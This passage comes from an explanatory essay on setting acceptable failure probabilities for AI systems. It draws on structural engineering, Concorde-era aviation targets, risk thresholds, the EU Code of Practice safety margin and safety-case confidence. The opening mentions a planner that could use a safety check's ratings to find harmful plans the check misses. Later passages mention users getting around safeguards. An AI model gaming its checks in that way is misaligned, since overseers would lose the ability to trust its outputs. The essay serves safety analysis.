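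Limiting the search takes little effort, but it requires choosing when to stop. Tian and colleagues used separate problems to choose a stopping round, which raised success on the Wall task from 39% to 56%, but only from 64% to 68% on a task in which a robot arm moves a cube. Capping the number of plans submitted to the check gives a firmer limit, provided the planner can't use the check's ratings to search for harmful plans the check would miss. Under that condition, with ten attempts and a miss rate of 1 in 1,000 for each, the chance of a harmful plan passing is at most 1%.

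Restricting the system to the tested range requires knowing which quantities define that range. When Tian and colleagues kept every action within the range of the training data, the share of lost problems fell from 52% to 37% on the Wall task but stayed at 16% for the cube. The planner had combined ordinary actions into sequences that the model predicted badly. Similarly, a rule that limited only span would have allowed the Tacoma Narrows suspension bridge, which had the third-longest span of its time. A rule on width or deck weight might have stopped it, but only if someone had suspected that those quantities mattered.

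Tian and colleagues had more success with a consistency check. A small neural network infers which actions produced the predicted states, and the planner penalises plans whose actions differ from the inferred ones. The check raised success on the Wall task to 76% without correcting the faulty data. But it gives no failure probability, and it brought no significant gain for planners that already had little trouble.

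Recalibrating after near misses can catch problems that nobody thought to test for. This requires near misses to occur before accidents and developers to record what the model predicted each time. A robot that expected to stop two metres from a wall and stopped five centimetres away did no damage, but the error belongs in the calibration data. Developers also need to act on such cases. Several suspension bridges had moved alarmingly in the wind before Tacoma Narrows fell, and engineers added cables to some of them without understanding the cause. When the cables of newer cable-stayed bridges began to vibrate in the 1990s, engineers fitted dampers, and by 2004 no completed bridge of that type had collapsed catastrophically. Petroski still worried that these repairs had made engineers confident they could fix any problem after it appeared.

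## What target would an AI system be held to, and who would set it?

Structural engineers took their target failure probabilities from existing designs, the cost of failures, or limits on the risk to life. Each of these is harder to use for AI.

### Copying, costs and lives

The 1980 American study could take its target reliability from existing beams because engineers agreed that they were safe enough. AI developers have no comparable set of accepted designs. *Bounding the Black Box* (2026), a proposal for certifying AI systems statistically, points out that AI is moving into work such as emergency response and urgent medical decisions, where people used to rely on instinct. Society has never agreed on an acceptable failure rate for these tasks, and there is no accident record to derive one from.

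A regulator could borrow a target from another industry instead. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, report that most regulators seem to have done this. Many of them limit any one person's yearly risk of death to 1 in a million, but their limits for disasters vary much more. For an accident that kills 1,000 people, the acceptable yearly probability ranges from 1 in a million to 1 in 100 billion, so the choice of industry could change the target by a factor of 100,000.

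A risk limit borrowed from another industry must also specify the period and the dangers it covers. Aviation regulators count risk per flight hour and nuclear regulators per reactor-year. Koessler and colleagues suggest that twelve months might suit AI companies, but a limit on harm within a year would miss a biological weapon that takes several years to develop. American rocket launches once had separate limits of 30 in a million each for debris, toxic gas and blast. A single limit of 100 in a million for all three later replaced them, which left the total about the same. If an AI company could divide one risk into many narrow ones and apply the same limit to each, it could take much more risk overall.

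A cost-benefit calculation requires the price of extra safety and the cost of a failure. Nobody knows how much safer a given sum would make an AI system, and the cost of the worst failures may have no upper limit. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, note that even a negligible chance of existential catastrophe seems to make the severity infinite. If the cost of failure is infinite, the failure probability that minimizes total cost is zero, a target no system can meet.

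Their answer is the British principle that a risk should be "as low as reasonably practicable". It lets the owner of a risk stop reducing it when further safety would cost grossly more than it is worth. But someone has to put a finite value on preventing the disaster, because no expense is disproportionate to an infinite benefit.

The benefits of AI are also hard to measure. Shipping regulators estimated aviation's benefits from company revenue, calculated the benefit per death, and applied that ratio to ships. Koessler and colleagues warn that AI companies' revenue may leave out much of what they contribute to science.

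Limits on risk to life were written for people in or near one structure, whereas an AI system can harm people anywhere. Applied to the whole world, a limit of 1 in a million per person per year would allow about 8,000 deaths a year. A 1 in a million chance each year of killing everyone at once would meet the same limit. Large disasters therefore need a limit of their own, but the existing formulas give very different limits at that scale. Allen's formula allows 20 times the yearly probability that CIRIA's does for an office with 100 people, and 2,000 times for an event that threatens a million people, where Allen's limit is 1 in 100 million and CIRIA's is 1 in 200 billion.

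### Aviation's one in a billion

Aviation limits each aircraft system failure that would kill several people, usually with the loss of the aircraft, to about one occurrence per billion flight hours. *Bounding the Black Box* attributes this figure to expert consensus and recommends a similar process for AI.

The number has rougher origins than that suggests. The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), guidance from the American aviation regulator, traces it to the certification of Concorde in the 1960s. British regulators reasoned in three steps:

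1. Severe accidents happened about once in a million flight hours.
2. Faulty systems caused roughly 10% of them, which is one in 10 million hours.
3. An aircraft had at most a hundred different system failures that could destroy it, so each could have a hundredth of that total, or one in a billion hours.

The regulators therefore started from the accident rate at the time. They assumed the figure of a hundred because analysing every hazard together was impractical.

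Nobody can confirm such a low rate by flying. By the 3/n rule, confirming it would take three billion hours without a failure, or a thousand years for a fleet of 1,000 aircraft that each fly 3,000 hours a year. Manufacturers instead calculate the rate from the failure rates of individual parts, which they can measure. If two independent parts each fail once in 100,000 hours, both will fail in the same hour about once in 10 billion hours. Because one event might disable both parts, the FAA also calls for studies of shared causes of failure.

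The one-in-a-billion figure covers only hazards that the FAA calls "statistically controllable", and other rules cover the rest. With narrow exceptions, no single failure, however unlikely, may cause a catastrophe. Some evacuation equipment is exempt from the probability rule because too many factors can lead to an evacuation, so the FAA requires particular design features or reliability tests instead. The FAA also considers numerical estimates of crew errors infeasible at present.

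When a complex system has too many possible states to test, its manufacturer can use "development assurance", which means writing down what the system must do, checking that these requirements are complete and correct, and verifying that the design meets them. Manufacturers do this more rigorously where a malfunction would do more harm. A learned world model is more like such a system than like a pump whose failure rate engineers can measure.

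Under the same guidance, engineers who don't have enough data on a new system to validate an important assumption should add conservatism to the analysis or the design, or show that the conclusion doesn't depend on that assumption. Data from service may later justify relaxing the added conservatism, for example by allowing longer intervals between checks. An AI developer could similarly start with a strict pessimism setting and loosen it as evidence accumulates.

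The FAA says its probabilities are not goals for the accident rate, and that meeting them is not enough if experience shows that a failure can happen. It has kept the Concorde figures because aircraft designed with them and the other rules have had an acceptable record. That record supports the whole set of rules, so an AI regulator who copied only the probabilities could not rely on that record.

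### Should AI companies have explicit risk limits?

A risk threshold states how likely a given harm may be. For example, a company might decide that releasing a model may increase the chance of someone acquiring a biological weapon by at most 0.01%. Koessler and colleagues give five arguments for such thresholds:

- They refer directly to harm to society, whereas a test of a model's abilities may measure something harmless.
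- They allow the same limit for different dangers, such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, so that companies can divide their safety work sensibly.
- They connect risk estimates to decisions, so a company can't produce an estimate and then ignore it.
- A company that sets its limit in advance can't decide afterwards that whatever risk it found is acceptable.
- They leave companies free to find better or cheaper ways of reducing the risk.

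Their main argument against risk thresholds is that the estimates are unreliable. There have been few incidents to learn from, and researchers have a poor understanding of why AI systems fail. The relevant knowledge is also divided, because companies know what their models can do while governments have intelligence about who might misuse them. A general-purpose model also has too many uses for anyone to foresee every consequence.

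A strict limit also gives companies a reason to produce low estimates of risk. One remedy is to give each step of a possible attack to a different assessor, so that nobody can easily manipulate the overall estimate. The last objection is that a limit forces people to agree on questions such as the value of a life. Koessler and colleagues reply that companies already answer these questions implicitly whenever they release a model.

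They conclude that risk thresholds should inform decisions without determining them. They recommend that companies first choose an acceptable risk, then model how an AI system's abilities could lead to harm, and finally work out which abilities would push the risk over the limit. Companies would then routinely test only for those abilities. Structural codes also leave designers with only a simple check, but the committees that wrote the codes could base their calculations on measured loads and strengths. AI companies have far less data for modeling how abilities lead to harm.

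### What developers use instead

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all define capability thresholds, according to *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026). When a model reaches one, the company has to strengthen security or restrict the model's use. Some regulators use an even simpler measure, the amount of computation used in training. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Training computation is easy to measure, but it is a weak guide to the probability of harm.

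Most of the companies' thresholds include no probability. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) describes them as largely qualitative or based on capabilities, and criticises phrases such as "meaningful uplift" in making biological weapons as too vague to enforce consistently. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes one developer that calls a risk critical if its model would "uniquely enable" someone to carry out a threat scenario. If "uniquely" means that no other available tool could enable the scenario, a second, equally dangerous model could fall below the threshold.

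In *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) add that capability thresholds mainly capture whether harm is possible and often neglect outside factors that affect how likely it is. For example, if a model can explain an attack, the same test score would trigger the same safeguards whether nobody is in a position to carry out the attack or thousands of people could attempt it tomorrow.

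Many developers also judge a model by its marginal risk, the risk it adds to some baseline. They use different baselines, including human performance, the state of the world at an earlier date, their own previous model and their competitors' models. European transport regulators similarly require a new system to be at least as safe as the best existing ones, so a railway that meets the rule can't be more dangerous than its predecessors. But if an AI developer accepts a small increase in risk with each release and uses each new model as the next baseline, the total risk can grow without any single increase looking serious. Ten releases that each add 10% would multiply the risk by about 2.6.

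Koessler and colleagues describe a related problem, in which every company assumes that its rivals will soon release something equally dangerous and can therefore argue that its own model adds almost no risk. A fixed limit on the total risk would prevent this, but someone would have to divide that total among the companies.

Ziosi and colleagues say that developers often use no safety margin. A company without one treats its test results as exact. If its tests fail to bring out a model's full abilities, it may conclude that the model is below a threshold it has already crossed.

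### The EU's safety margin

European rules do ask for a margin. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of its Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, asks developers of the most advanced models to sort each serious risk into tiers. The tiers must be measurable and based on what the model can do, and at least one must be higher than the model has reached. When developers decide whether a risk is acceptable, they must include a safety margin that allows for three kinds of error:

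- The model may become more capable after the assessment.
- The assessment may be wrong, for example because the tests didn't bring out everything the model can do.
- The safeguards may fail, for example because users find a way around them.

The Code gives no number for this margin and says only that it must be "appropriate". Developers must estimate the probability and severity of each harm, but can do so in words, such as "unlikely" and "high". They must explain their margin in a report to the EU's AI Office and describe the conditions under which their reasoning would stop being valid. An official can therefore challenge a weak explanation, but has no figure to compare the margin with.

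A developer could calculate part of this margin with the engineers' method. The Code mentions the accuracy of similar assessments in the past as something to consider, and the ratio between later and earlier test results would measure it. Suppose a company estimates the longest hacking task that each new model can complete. For ten earlier models, the true figure later turned out to be typically 10% higher than the estimate, and the logarithms of the ratios had a standard deviation of 0.15. To keep the chance of an underestimate to 1 in 100, the company would multiply its next estimate by

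1.10 × exp(2.33 × 0.15) = 1.56

It would then add the stronger safeguards once a model's measured score reached 64% of the threshold. But with only ten earlier models, the true spread could plausibly be from about 0.10 to 0.27, which puts the multiplier between 1.4 and 2.1. The next model may also differ from the earlier ones in ways that make past errors a poor guide. The 1 in 100 is the chance of underestimating what the model can do, not the chance that the model will cause harm.

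The AI Act's duties for general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025, as ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) explains. The Code is voluntary, but following it is the standard way to show compliance. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, thinks the Code's safety chapter may also indicate what governments elsewhere will expect. If so, they may adopt the requirement for a margin even though no one has decided how large it should be.

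### Can anyone estimate the risk well enough?

Many safety-critical industries use a safety case, a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, tried to quantify how much confidence such an argument deserves. They took a small part of a published safety case about cyberattacks, the argument that if criminals used a model for a new type of attack, people would detect it and take the model offline within seven days.

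This part of the argument depends on seven components, and all of them have to hold. If the components are independent, their probabilities multiply. To be 95% confident in the conclusion, a reader therefore needs a confidence in each component of

0.95^(1/7) = 0.993

With less generous numbers, confidence falls quickly. When the researchers assigned probabilities of 60%, 90% and 80% to the three main claims, and allowed for some doubt about the reasoning connecting them, their confidence in the conclusion was only about 20%. A full safety case has many more components, and if there were seventy, each would need a confidence of 99.93%.

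Separate lines of support can make an argument more reliable. If either of two independent arguments would be enough, and each has an 80% chance of being sound, the chance that at least one is sound is 96%. But two arguments that rely on the same test or the same world model aren't independent.

Doubt about the argument also limits how low a target can usefully be. Suppose a safety case concludes that the yearly risk of a disaster is 1 in a million, and a regulator is 95% confident in the reasoning. If the risk would be 1 in 1,000 when the reasoning is wrong, the overall risk is

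0.95 × 0.000001 + 0.05 × 0.001 = about 1 in 20,000

This total is fifty times the stated figure, and nearly all of it comes from the 5% chance of a mistake. Halving that chance would nearly halve the total, while lowering the calculated risk from 1 in a million to 1 in a billion would barely change it.

Barrett and colleagues found the probabilities hard to justify, but they think trying to estimate them improves a safety case because it shows which doubts matter most. They also propose using language models in place of a panel of experts, so that other people can repeat the estimates. But repeatable estimates can still be wrong, and models with similar training may share the same mistakes.

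Feakins and colleagues, who specialize in conventional safety engineering, object more broadly that safety cases for AI mostly argue that a finished model is safe because tests found no serious problem. An aircraft engine is safe to use because of decisions engineers made throughout its development, and tests are only part of the case for its safety. Feakins and colleagues expect many quantitative methods to struggle with AI systems, and they regard careful qualitative argument as legitimate. They also note that AI has no established standards from which developers could derive specific safety requirements.

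Other researchers are trying to improve the risk estimates. Ziosi and colleagues describe a method that breaks an attack into steps, estimates how much AI help changes each one, and combines the results into an overall risk. Researchers have applied it to nine kinds of cyberattack. Cybercrime suits the method because it happens often enough to provide a baseline. There is no such history for a loss of human control over an AI system, and Ziosi and colleagues warn that a precise score can hide how little anyone knows.

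How accurate a risk estimate must be depends on how a regulator uses it. A rough estimate may be enough to show that one safeguard reduces risk more than another, just as engineers use β to compare designs without treating it as a forecast. Forbidding a model because its risk is 2 in a million instead of 1 in a million would require far better estimates than anyone can make now.

### Who would decide?

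Today AI companies mostly choose their own thresholds. In aviation, as Ziosi and colleagues point out, the regulator sets the acceptable frequency of catastrophic failures and manufacturers have to meet it. Koessler and colleagues consider regulators the most legitimate choice to set thresholds for AI too, because the harm would fall on people outside the company. They suggest that, until risk estimates improve, crossing a risk threshold could oblige a company to notify its board or a regulator, which might have the power to veto a release.

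Dalrymple and colleagues go further, arguing that collective deliberation should ideally determine the risk criteria. They suggest that society could set a curve showing how often harm of each size is allowed to happen in a year. *Bounding the Black Box* similarly proposes that the public decide on acceptable failure rates and that standards bodies turn them into technical rules. When the paper appeared in April 2026, no major jurisdiction had begun to do this.

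Engineers seldom involved the public to this extent, although American nuclear regulators did consult the public on their safety goals. Wider consultation is easier to justify for AI, because building-code committees mostly preserved a level of safety that people already lived with, while whoever sets a target for AI would have to choose a new one.

Even a clear public decision would leave much technical work. Suppose that people accept a yearly chance of 1 in 10,000 that AI causes a certain kind of disaster, and that regulators divide it equally among ten companies, so each is allowed 1 in 100,000. If a company's systems take a billion actions a year, and every action could cause the disaster, a guardrail would have to keep the risk of each action below 1 in 100 trillion. If the company could show that only 1,000 of those actions could cause it, the limit for each of them would be 1 in 100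 million. By the 3/n rule, confirming that limit through testing alone would still take 300 million trials without a failure.
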